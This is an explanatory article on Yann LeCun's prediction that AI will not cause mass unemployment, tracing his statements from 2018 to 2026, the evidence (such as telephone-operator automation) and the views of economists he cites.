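# Yann LeCun's prediction that AI will not cause mass unemployment

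## What LeCun predicted, and when and where he said it

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist, has predicted since 2023 that artificial intelligence will change which jobs people do without causing mass unemployment. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), prepared for the US Senate, he says he joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to build its AI research division and became its chief AI scientist in 2018. He left in late 2025. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a start-up, and professor at New York University.

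LeCun is not an economist, and when he makes this prediction he usually adds that economists told him so or that people should ask them. Some other AI leaders expect far worse effects on jobs, especially Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Much of what LeCun said about jobs in 2026 was a reply to Amodei.

### What counts as mass unemployment

In official statistics, the labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the participation rate is the share of the adult population in the labour force. Mass unemployment has no official definition, and LeCun has attached no percentage to it. The term ordinarily means that a very high share of the labour force wants work and cannot find it.

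When people lose their jobs and stop looking for work, the participation rate can fall sharply while the unemployment rate barely rises. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 work and 30 are looking for work. The unemployment rate is 30 out of 630, or 4.8 per cent, and participation is 63 per cent. Then 100 of the workers lose their jobs. If all of them keep looking, the unemployment rate jumps to 20.6 per cent. If all of them give up, it rises only to 30 out of 530, or 5.7 per cent, as it might in a mild slowdown, but participation drops to 53 per cent. Someone who checked LeCun's prediction against the unemployment rate alone would miss the job losses in the second case almost entirely.

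Unemployment in the United States reached about 25 per cent in 1933 and, by the standard estimates, stayed above 14 per cent for the rest of that decade. Nobody disputes that this was mass unemployment. The rate peaked at 10.8 per cent in late 1982 and at 10.0 per cent in October 2009, both times in a deep recession. It hit 14.8 per cent in April 2020, with much of the economy shut down because of Covid-19, but was below 7 per cent by December. A very high rate can therefore be brief, which matters for what LeCun has and has not ruled out.

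### The statements from 2018 to 2024

LeCun made an early version of this prediction in February 2018, years before chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, systems trained to predict text) reached the public. In a Reddit question-and-answer session with LeCun, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a high-school teacher asked which jobs machines were most likely to replace. The Next Web's *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft gurus say AI will help workers* (2018) quotes LeCun's answer: "AI will not replace jobs, but it will transform them." He added that AI would make every job more efficient. Read literally, this is bolder than anything he has said since, because it implies that no occupation will disappear, though he prefaced it with "in general." Norvig answered more cautiously that he expected most fields to be safe but that the number of people each job needs would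 change.

In May 2023, LeCun appeared on 20VC, a podcast about venture capital. The producers' notes for the episode, *Yann LeCun on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Dominate Humanity* (2023), put in quotation marks, as his view after speaking to many economists, "no economist thinks AI will replace jobs". The episode's full title makes a much weaker claim, that no economists believe AI will replace *all* jobs. Even an economist who expected AI to eliminate half of all employment could agree with that. Taken literally, the quotation means that no economist expects any job to go, but LeCun can hardly have meant this, since the notes also mention his opinion on which jobs are under more immediate threat. The notes are a producer's summary written as a list of teaser questions, so they are weak evidence of his exact words. They do show that by the spring of 2023 he was already citing economists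 in general without naming any, and that he expected the transition to be much slower than most people thought.

A month later, LeCun told the BBC that AI would not put a lot of people out of work permanently, according to a June 2023 TechSpot report. He also said that work could change, since nobody knows what the most prominent jobs will be in 20 years. TechSpot paraphrased both remarks and did not say where he made them. It also reported that he compared talk of AI safety to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reports hearing him make that comparison at a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June, so the remark about jobs very probably comes from the same event. If "permanently" was LeCun's word, he was conceding that AI might put a lot of people out of work for a while.

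On 19 September 2023 LeCun testified before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. His prepared statement made no forecast about employment. Senators raised job losses more than once, but LeCun discussed them only near the end, when Senator Angus King interrupted his answer about open-source software to ask about the impact on jobs. According to the committee's transcript, *Open Hearing* (2024), he began his reply with "What I learned about this is from Daron Acemoglu". Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. LeCun then said that we have no idea what the major jobs will be in 20 years, and that "There will be new jobs; we can't imagine them today."

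The exchange shows that LeCun had publicly named an economist as an authority by September 2023. When King interrupted, LeCun was describing a future, perhaps a decade or two off, in which AI has reached human-level intelligence and everyone has a staff of artificial assistants that may be smarter than the people they work for. He gave his answer about new jobs in the middle of that description and then said he would "continue on this picture". His answer therefore doesn't rest only on today's chatbots being too limited to take people's work, although he does think they are limited. In that answer, he didn't say how many new jobs there would be or whether there would be enough, and he didn't mention mass unemployment.

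TIME interviewed LeCun on 26 January 2024, mostly about open source, the limits of LLMs and the risk of human extinction. The published interview contains nothing about employment.

LeCun made his fullest statement in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, starting at 2 hours 44 minutes in the podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He had been discussing the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic, which he said had served in part to protect a powerful corporation of calligraphers. He asked who today's calligraphers would be, meaning the people who want AI regulated to protect their jobs, and granted that the effect on the labour market was "a real question". He said that economists "much more expert at this than I am" tell him we are not going to run out of jobs, and continued, "This is not going to cause mass unemployment." He expected a gradual shift from some professions to others,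 and said of the professions that will be "hot" in 10 or 15 years that "we have no idea today what they're going to be". His example was the mobile app developer, a job nobody could have named 20 years earlier because smartphones did not exist.

These are his own words, allowing for small slips in a transcript made by hand, and they are the best text of the prediction as he made it while at Meta. He names no economist. He says that the change will be gradual and rules out mass unemployment without any qualifier about time, whereas in the BBC remark, as TechSpot paraphrased it, he ruled out *permanent* job loss on a large scale.

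### The restatements of 2026

In April 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun returned to the subject in a harsher tone. He was responding to a clip circulating on X in which Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of certain kinds of office jobs within a few years. "Dario is wrong," LeCun wrote, adding that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions" on the labour market. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026), dated 19 April, gives the rest of the post, in which LeCun told readers not to listen to Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bengio, Hinton "or me on this topic", but to economists who have spent their careers on it. When someone pointed out that the clip was months old, LeCun replied that it was "still wrong, destructive, and dangerous".

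MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* collects several of LeCun's follow-up posts, which contain more of the prediction. He wrote that technological progress has always displaced or eliminated some professions, but that "this has never caused long-term mass unemployment". He described AI as just another technological revolution. Asked about the large layoffs that companies were then announcing, he called AI "a good scapegoat" and suspected that uncertainty about international trade was a much bigger cause. He acknowledged that technology causes "temporary shifts in some jobs", but said it never causes mass unemployment in the long term.

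In the same April 2026 posts, LeCun listed his economists: Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Andrew McAfee and David Autor. Of these, people most often associate Brynjolfsson, who studies the economics of digital technology at Stanford University, with LeCun's claim, but these posts are the earliest found in which LeCun names him. Ding had mentioned Brynjolfsson at the 2023 Senate hearing, on the separate question of how to measure productivity gains from digital technology. LeCun posts a great deal, so he may well have named Brynjolfsson earlier, but a list from two years later is not enough evidence to attribute the March 2024 statement to Brynjolfsson.

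The next month, in an interview for the news site Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, LeCun called the idea that AI will erase 20 per cent of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He saw "nothing qualitatively different" about AI compared with earlier technological revolutions, and expected some roles to disappear and new ones to emerge, as before. He said new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their productivity gains. He again told people to ignore chief executives on this question, because they have "a vested interest" in talking up their products, and to leave it to economists.

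Only the two rude words in the remark about 20 per cent are quoted from LeCun. The figure is the journalist's, and so is the surrounding wording, which is ambiguous. The claim LeCun rejected could be that a fifth of today's jobs will disappear over 15 years while new ones replace them, in which case unemployment need not rise, or that the economy will have a fifth fewer jobs in total, which would be a catastrophe on the scale of the 1930s. His remark about new roles emerging suggests that he was rejecting a net loss, but the text is not clear enough to be sure.

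According to Axios, LeCun also used the phrase "extremely destructive" in that interview, about fears of human extinction. The headline of Angelo (2026), *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, a Fortune article of 5 May, applies it instead to executives who hype job losses. LeCun did mention jobs in the same remark, which was about teenagers who had grown depressed after reading that AI would take their future work and then kill everyone.

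Fortune published its own interview with LeCun, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), on 1 October 2026. It advertised the interview as covering recent incidents with rogue AI agents, the effective altruism movement and his plans for AMI Labs. A summary for The Next Web, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), highlighted the agents, the movement and LeCun's contempt for Amodei. Employment is on neither list, so the April posts and the Axios interview are the restatements left to test.

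### What the prediction commits him to

Taken together, LeCun's statements predict that AI will not leave a very large share of the people who want work unable to find it for years on end. The prediction is about long-run employment across the whole economy, so it could still be true if particular occupations disappeared, as LeCun expects some will. It includes no percentage, country or deadline. It also doesn't cover pay, so it would still be correct if displaced accountants all found work at half their old salary.

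His wording has changed. In March 2024 he ruled out mass unemployment of any duration, but in April 2026 he ruled it out only in the "long-term". Three years of 15 per cent unemployment followed by a recovery would refute what he told Fridman but not the later posts. The later wording is fairer to test, partly because it matches the "permanently" he used in 2023, but it is also much harder to refute.

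The clearest evidence against LeCun's prediction would be an unemployment rate that rose past the peaks of 1982 and 2009, to somewhere above 10 per cent, and stayed there for about five years while output kept growing. These thresholds are suggestions, as LeCun has not given any. The output condition distinguishes the effects of technology from those of a recession, when firms cut workers because they are selling less. An economy that produced more every year with ever fewer workers would look like what he says cannot happen. A large and lasting fall in labour force participation would count equally if it occurred among people aged about 25 to 54, where neither retirement nor study explains it, and if surveys found that they still wanted jobs. So would evidence that people displaced from one occupation after another were still out of work years later because no other occupation was growing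 fast enough to employ them.

A wave of layoffs, a collapse in hiring for junior programmers, or one bad year in the national employment figures would not refute LeCun's prediction. Some of these could still count against a secondary claim he made to Fridman, that the shift between professions would be gradual. A large occupation that lost nearly all its workers within two or three years would be evidence against that claim, even if they all found other work.

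The prediction is hard to test because LeCun gave no deadline. If unemployment rose, a defender could call it temporary for at least the first several years. Low unemployment in 2026 does not do much to confirm the prediction either, because LeCun says the productivity gains take around 15 years to arrive. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they would arrive in about 2037.

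## Why he expects jobs to change and not to run out

LeCun has given his reasons piecemeal, in the same interviews and posts as the prediction. They amount to four premises. The first is that earlier technologies eliminated professions without causing lasting mass unemployment, and that AI is the same kind of technology. The second is that new occupations will appear that nobody can name yet. The third is that productivity gains take about 15 years to arrive, which gives people time to change occupations. The fourth is that AI will work as a staff of assistants that each person directs, so people will still have work to do.

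### AI as one more technological revolution

LeCun argues mainly from history. He told Axios that AI is "just another set of tools that makes us more efficient". His favourite comparison is the printing press. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he credited it with the Enlightenment and the American and French revolutions, blamed it for 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, and said he doubted that anyone today would call its overall effect negative. He cites the Ottoman ban on Arabic printing, which protected calligraphers, as a cautionary tale.

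The Ottoman story is weak evidence about employment. LeCun got the part about the calligraphers from Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and some historians doubt that the sultans ever imposed a formal ban. Even if every detail is right, the story is about the harm of blocking a technology, so someone could agree that the Ottomans made a terrible mistake and still expect AI to put a third of the labour force out of work.

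The history of telephone operators is a much better test. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened when AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, replaced its operators with mechanical switches and dial telephones. AT&T converted over half of the network between 1920 and 1940, one city at a time, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare young women's employment before and after each conversion with employment in similar cities that still had manual exchanges. After a conversion, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent, but the share of young women in work did not fall. Those who would once have become operators became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead, and the limited wage data show no sign that pay fell much. The women who already worked as operators did worse. Ten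 years later they were less likely to have any job, and those who had one were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation.

This is close to what LeCun predicts, although ten years is a long time for what he calls a temporary shift. But telephone operators were only about 2 per cent of working women, and a mechanical switch could only connect calls, so jobs such as typing and waiting tables were still open to women.

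LeCun's critics think that AI will keep new kinds of work from absorbing displaced workers. If an AI system can learn a new task as quickly as a displaced worker can, growing demand for that task need not create jobs for people. Amodei made this argument in a January 2026 essay, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans". *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar...* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces how Amodei's forecasts have changed. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. A year later he sounded rather like LeCun, saying that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent expands to fill people's time. The next month, he said lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

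Hinton has made a similar argument. According to Fore (2026), he told Senator Bernie Sanders in November 2025 that massive unemployment seemed "very likely to a large number of people", and that he did not expect nearly as many new jobs as those lost. He also compared forecasting AI to driving in fog, because we can see a year or two ahead but have no idea what will happen in ten years. LeCun (2026) wrote on X in April that he loves Hinton, but that Hinton "understands even less than Dario" about technological revolutions and the labour market, which questions Hinton's expertise without addressing his argument.

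The most recent of these forecasts comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who now runs the start-up 01.AI. In 2019 he predicted that AI could displace about 40 per cent of the world's jobs within 15 years. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%...* that on 2 December 2026 Lee called that figure "a very conservative estimate", because LLMs and agents had advanced faster than he expected.

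But Lee is counting displaced jobs, not people left without work. Alongside Lee's forecast, Ganglani cites a September 2026 projection by the McKinsey Global Institute that the US economy will lose roughly 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million. About 160 million Americans work, and the projected losses equal more than a fifth of that number. If the 20 per cent claim that LeCun called ridiculous referred to gross losses, it is compatible with his own forecast. (McKinsey also found that only about one in seven displaced workers will have a smooth path to a new job.) Amodei's forecast does contradict LeCun's, because it gives an unemployment rate and a date.

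Peter McCrory, Amodei's head of economics, offers LeCun some support on whether AI can substitute for workers. In a July 2026 essay that Lichtenberg describes, McCrory wrote that there is no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue for which Claude, Anthropic's model, handles every task, and that complex work still depends on people to direct the system and catch its errors. While that remains true, displaced workers have other work to move to, and the historical record is a fair guide. After that, the record can't be used to predict what will happen, because no earlier machine could do most of what people do.

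### Occupations nobody can name yet

LeCun's example of a job that nobody foresaw is the mobile app developer. The example rebuts the argument that displaced accountants will have nothing to do because we cannot think of anything. But our failure to foresee jobs is not evidence that they will come, since we would also fail to foresee any if none were coming. The case for expecting new jobs has to be that new work turned up every previous time, which is the argument from history again, with the same weakness.

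People also fail to foresee which jobs machines will take over. In a 1964 book on technology and women's work, excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist (2020), Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the relative decline of telephone operators might be nearly over. She wrote that no foreseeable machine could completely handle person-to-person calls, credit-card calls, emergency calls and many others. An AT&T vice-president expected to need about as many operators as before, "perhaps more". By 1984 the telecommunications industry employed only about 40,000 operators. Their mistake is a reason to doubt lists of what AI will never be able to do.

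LeCun's argument may not need occupations that nobody can yet imagine. Typing and waiting at tables were not new in the 1920s, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. They checked whether cheaper telephone service or new technical jobs in the telephone industry could explain the recovery, and concluded that the most likely cause was employers finding new uses for workers who had suddenly become easier to hire. This explains how lost jobs can be replaced, which the example of the app developer does not. But in cities that depended on manufacturing, and in those where the Great Depression had cut demand, the job losses seem to have outweighed the new work.

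### The 15-year delay

The 15-year lag is one reason LeCun is so confident, according to Axios. Telephone switching took far longer to automate. In *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the economist says that the automatic switch dates from 1892, the number of human operators peaked in 1920, and the last operator kept her job until about 1980.

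Webb is right about the delay but not about the peak. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* gives 190,000 telephone operators in 1920, 249,000 in 1930, 214,000 in 1940, 372,000 in 1960 and 420,000 in 1970. These counts cover all employers, including offices and hotels that ran their own switchboards. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) credits the invention to Almon Strowger and dates it to March 1889, slightly earlier than Webb does. The United States therefore had more telephone operators in 1970, about 80 years after the invention of a machine to replace them, than ever before.

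AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. The share of its telephones with dials had reached 32 per cent by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. It converted its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay partly to how much else depended on the operators, who also timed calls for billing, helped confused callers and dealt with emergencies. Dial service also required new handsets, new directories, a new kind of telephone number and sometimes new buildings. Callers had always asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T had to put letters on the dial before they could enter an exchange themselves. In small towns the machines saved so little labour that for decades they were not worth buying.

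Yet LeCun has also described AI spreading quickly. He told Manyika that within 18 months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, "basically every mobile speech recognition system" used a neural network. He said this taught him how quickly people adopt a technology "when it actually brings something to the table". Chatbots spread even faster, and by a widely reported estimate ChatGPT had 100 million users about two months after its release. By contrast, Webb says electricity and computers each took 30 years to reach 50 per cent adoption.

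These examples conflict less than they seem to. A phone maker can swap one speech recogniser for a better one and change almost nothing else, and someone who asks a chatbot to polish a letter doesn't have to change anything. Feigenbaum and Gross distinguish automating a standalone task like these from automating one that is closely connected to many others. An insurer that wants AI to settle its claims has to do the second, and a delay of 15 years is believable there. But AI agents may make such tasks easier to automate. An agent that reads the same emails, fills in the same forms and uses the same software as a clerk requires much less reorganisation than the dial telephone did. If firms can add agents to their offices as they are, past delays are a poor guide to how soon AI could take over the very jobs Amodei worries about.

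A delay also doesn't reduce the number of jobs eventually lost, but it makes the losses easier to absorb. Webb points out that a firm with high staff turnover can shrink by not hiring, without having to dismiss anyone. AT&T lost up to 40 per cent of its operators a year, according to the working-paper version of *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020). The losses then fall on young people looking for a first job. A change that is slow across a country can also still be sudden in one place. Switching a telephone exchange from manual to dial service, for example, took a few minutes.

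### A staff of assistants for everyone

LeCun told Fridman that he expects each of us to become "the boss of a staff of super smart virtual people". He says this should worry us no more than managing colleagues smarter than ourselves, which he has done for years. It is not obvious what the boss contributes if the assistants are smarter. Asked by Manyika about scientists, LeCun said people will still tell the systems what to work on, because the tools are meant to help us "as a species or society".

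That explains why people should stay in charge, but not why an employer would pay many of them to do it. Lee's picture is almost the same as LeCun's. He told the conference that AI "can't take accountability", so every consequential task needs a human who directs the AI workers and answers to the board. Yet he also imagines a company adding 10,000 AI workers, and he expects AI to displace well over 40 per cent of jobs. LeCun's prediction depends on how many people a firm needs to direct its AI workers, and he gives no reason to think the number will be large.

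Economists have a better argument for why people would still have work, called comparative advantage. It is that even someone who is worse at everything can usefully do the tasks they are least bad at. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 20 reports or settle 40 complaints, while a person can write one report or settle four complaints. The AI gives up half a report for each complaint it settles, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report, so she should take the complaints. The four she settles in an hour would have taken the AI six minutes, in which it can write two reports, whereas she would have written only one.

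This works only while AI time is scarce enough to be worth saving, and it doesn't guarantee her any minimum pay. If an hour of the AI costs $50, the firm can have the four complaints she handles in an hour settled for $5, so it will never pay her more than $5 an hour. If the price of the AI falls to $10, the most it will pay her is $1. Minimum-wage laws would forbid such a job, and few people would take it anyway. Comparative advantage preserves work only for people who are willing and allowed to work at whatever wage results. Low pay alone would not refute LeCun, but if people gave up on work because it paid a dollar an hour, labor-force participation would fall. Amodei's January essay warned of this kind of outcome, with a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or very badly paid.

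### What happens when workers become more productive

In the nearer future, when AI speeds people up but does not match them, the number of jobs in an industry depends on how customers respond to lower prices. If an industry has 100 workers and AI makes each of them 25 per cent more productive, each unit takes 1/1.25, or 0.8, as much labour as before. If labour is the only cost and firms pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 20 per cent.

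How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If e is the same at every price, the quantity bought grows by a factor of 1.25^e. Each worker produces 1.25 times as much, so the industry needs 100 × 1.25^e ÷ 1.25 workers, or 100 × 1.25^(e−1).

| Elasticity (e) | Output (was 100) | Workers (were 100) |
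|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 |

Webb's example of high elasticity is the cash machine. It reduced the number of staff in each bank branch, but branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened many more of them, and total branch employment rose (though the number of US bank tellers has since fallen a good deal). Demand would have to grow far more to preserve jobs in the case Amodei described, where automating 90 per cent of a job makes people about ten times as productive. If productivity is multiplied by 10 instead of 1.25, an elasticity of 0.5 leaves 32 workers out of 100, and an elasticity of 2 requires 1,000. Few products could keep an elasticity of 2 through a 90 per cent price cut, because people need a limited number of things like tax returns.

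The example leaves out the rest of the economy, which is where LeCun's case is strongest. When e is 0, customers save 20 per cent of what they used to spend, which equals the pay of the 20 workers who lost their jobs. If they spend it on other things that people make for the same wage, 20 jobs open up elsewhere. When e is 2, the industry hires 25 people with money that customers used to spend on other things, so other industries lose about 25 jobs. Either way, the total stays at 100. Under these assumptions, the elasticity affects where the jobs are but not how many there are, which matches LeCun's claim that jobs will change and not run out.

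The example's assumptions are optimistic. AI costs money, so part of the saving goes to chipmakers and AI companies instead of customers. Firms with little competition may keep the rest as profit. The other things people buy may also need hardly any labour, and if AI does a whole job with no person involved, employment in that job is zero whatever the elasticity. The example also assumes that people lose nothing by changing industries. Webb says that most workers who lose their jobs in big plant closures find others, but often at wages that stay around 25 per cent lower.

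### How much depends on the limits of LLMs

LeCun has long held that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI. In 2024 he told Fridman that intelligence needs an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that LLMs had these only in a very primitive way, if at all. He expected systems with all four to take "at least a decade and probably much more". Two years later he told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning".

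That is hard to maintain in December 2026 for work done at a computer. Agents built on LLMs often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and such models have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. LeCun could answer that these are not really LLMs any more, a point he made to Manyika about systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them. He may be right as a matter of computer science, but the distinction doesn't matter to an employer deciding whether to hire a junior analyst. His doubts about AI doing physical work, such as a robot clearing a dinner table, concern different jobs from the ones Amodei has in mind.

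LeCun's forecast doesn't depend on these limits, since his answer to the Senate already assumed human-level AI and his picture of a staff for everyone assumes assistants smarter than their boss. But the evidence for it relies on there being plenty of valuable work that AI cannot do. While there is, the telephone operators are a reasonable precedent, and the money saved on one product can pay people to make another. Without such work, his remaining arguments are that people will direct the AI, which may not require many of them, and that they will keep a comparative advantage, which may not pay them a living wage. Even McCrory, who wrote in July that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, conceded that standard economic models allow for something far more drastic if AI begins to automate innovation itself. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger for the next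 few years than for the 2040s, but since April 2026 his claim has been about the long term.

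## What the economists he relies on say

None of the five economists LeCun named in April 2026 (Aghion, Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu, McAfee and Autor) expects mass unemployment soon, so he represents them fairly on the main point. But some of their reasons contradict each other, and most of them worry much more than he does about wages, inequality and how little governments have prepared.

### Brynjolfsson's productivity boom

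Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, comes closest to LeCun's view. In September 2023 he told Fortune that he expected "a lot of disruption and change, but not mass unemployment", six months before LeCun said much the same to Fridman. *A top economist who studies AI says it will double productivity* (Colvin, 2023) also gives his reason. He and his colleagues had divided occupations into tasks, asked which ones machine learning could do, and found no occupation in which it could do them all. For example, reading images is only one of about 27 tasks that radiologists do, and another is explaining results to patients. McCrory was still saying much the same about Claude in July 2026.

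Brynjolfsson also forecast that productivity growth would roughly double over the next decade, from about 1.5 per cent a year. The article's headline describes this as a doubling of productivity itself, which is a far bigger claim. At 3 per cent a year, output per hour rises by 34 per cent in ten years, compared with 16 per cent at the old rate. Output per hour would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year to double in ten years.

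Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) give the arithmetic behind this optimism in *Machines of mind*. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive, and their work makes up 60 per cent of the economy, total output rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent, over a decade or two. If AI also makes scientists and managers 20 per cent more productive at innovation, productivity growth rises from 2 to 2.4 per cent a year, and the difference compounds.

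The same essay makes a better case for LeCun's claim than he has. Most people of working age have to work whether pay goes up or down, so those who lose their jobs look for others. Higher productivity raises national income, which increases the demand for labour. In the long run, wages adjust until there is full employment, so automation tends to affect pay more than employment. LeCun has repeated the reassuring part of this argument but not the caveats that Baily and colleagues add. They say it is "far from certain" that displaced workers will find other tasks this time, and that if machines can replace people across a wide range of work, the value of labour may decline while the economy booms.

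### Helping workers or replacing them

Brynjolfsson wants companies to favor AI that helps people do their work (augmentation) over AI that does the work in their place (automation). Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, explain that either can raise productivity, but that a focus on human-like AI reduces workers' bargaining power. Employees are in a poor position to ask for a raise if their employer can buy a machine that does the same job. Brynjolfsson calls this the "Turing Trap", after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. On this view, what happens to workers depends partly on what companies choose to build, so history alone can't guarantee a good outcome.

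Brynjolfsson's best-known evidence for augmentation is a study, with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, of 5,179 technical-support agents. About 1,300 of them got an LLM-based assistant that suggested replies for them to use, change or ignore. The company introduced it in phases, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents who didn't. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 14 per cent on average. The least experienced and least productive fifth gained up to 35 per cent, while the best fifth gained almost nothing and in some cases did slightly worse on customer satisfaction. The assistant had been trained on successful conversations, so it was in effect passing the best agents' methods on to beginners. During outages, agents who had been using it still did better than those who never had, which suggests that they had learned from it.

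*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a newer experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents. The gains may therefore depend a lot on the kind of customer support.

Neither result measures the effect on the number of jobs. If agents solve 14 per cent more problems an hour, a call centre needs about 12 per cent fewer agents to solve the same number. In 2023, Baily and colleagues warned that call centres might first use AI to assist staff and later let it handle more and more queries alone. By 2026, Brynjolfsson had found, in research on young workers, that hiring was falling in the occupations most vulnerable to AI, including call-centre customer support. His best example of augmentation therefore comes from an occupation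 where AI may now also be replacing people.

### The warning LeCun signed

At the 2026 summit of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Brynjolfsson was still "pretty confident" about productivity. But SIEPR's *AI’s on the job* also quotes him as "really concerned" that the gains will be uneven and that "a lot of people will be hurt in a significant way". He said governments were not providing the data and training needed, and "we're kind of flying blind".

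In July he went further, organising a public statement with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints it in full. The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, "over a vastly shorter time frame", and lists "large-scale job displacement" among the risks. Acemoglu was among the signatories, and Nusca's *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (2026) and The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see...* report that LeCun was too.

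LeCun's signature doesn't contradict his prediction, because displaced workers can find other jobs. But it is much harder to reconcile with his reasons for the prediction. Two months earlier he had told Axios that there was nothing qualitatively different about AI, and that productivity gains take about 15 years to arrive. The statement is an odd one for him to sign, even though it only says what AI "may" and "could" do and its organisers kept it vague enough for people with very different views to support.

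In August, Brynjolfsson still thought an AI job apocalypse was unlikely, though AI would probably affect entry-level jobs. He said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

### The other four

Autor, a labour economist at MIT, wrote in February 2024 that rich countries "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs", unless immigration policy changes massively. Ivanova (2024), in *Top labor economist says don’t believe the AI doom narrative*, quotes him calling this "a demographic fact", because everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 has already been born. LeCun told Fridman in March 2024 that economists say we are not going to run out of jobs, so he may have had Autor in mind, though he didn't name any economists.

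Demography is a weaker guarantee than Autor makes it sound. If AI could do most of the work, even a country with a shrinking population could have more workers than employers want. Autor worries about this, and calls a future in which human labour has no economic value "an ungovernable nightmare". He hopes that AI will let people with less training take on some of the work of doctors and lawyers, as nurse practitioners already do by diagnosing patients and prescribing drugs. But he thinks this will take deliberate policy.

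In September 2023 LeCun told senators only that there would be new jobs, and he credited Acemoglu, who went on to share the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Six weeks later Acemoglu himself told a Senate forum that AI could help workers, but that companies were using it for automation and surveillance, according to the MIT Stone Center. If they continued, he expected more inequality, limited wage growth and probably disappointing productivity too.

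Acemoglu has also estimated how much AI will add to total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts his estimate at about 0.07 percentage points a year. It is this low because he thought most of the tasks AI could affect were low in value or hard to automate reliably. Aghion, who shared the 2025 prize for his work on economic growth, and Simon Bunel used a similar approach and got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate amounts to a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent, and Aghion and Bunel's to a gain of 5 to 14 per cent.

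AI that can't do much wouldn't cause mass unemployment, but LeCun expects human-level AI, so Acemoglu's estimate gives little support to his long-term prediction. Brynjolfsson, who expects AI to do a great deal, has said he was puzzled by many of Acemoglu's projections (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We are driving in the fog*). Acemoglu has also grown more worried. He still doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters say, but The Next Web quotes him saying that if it did to office work what robots did to factories, only faster, it would be "really costly for people's livelihoods". He has described the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and human-level AI is LeCun's own long-standing research goal.

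Aghion's work offers LeCun better support. Karger and colleagues cite his 2019 paper with Benjamin and Charles Jones to show that, in standard models, rapid technological change has no long-run effect on employment and an unclear short-run effect. That fits LeCun's 2026 wording almost exactly. But Aghion and Bunel think AI's boost to growth will probably be temporary unless AI starts to automate the production of ideas. Charles Jones told the SIEPR summit that a world of explosive growth would very likely be highly unequal.

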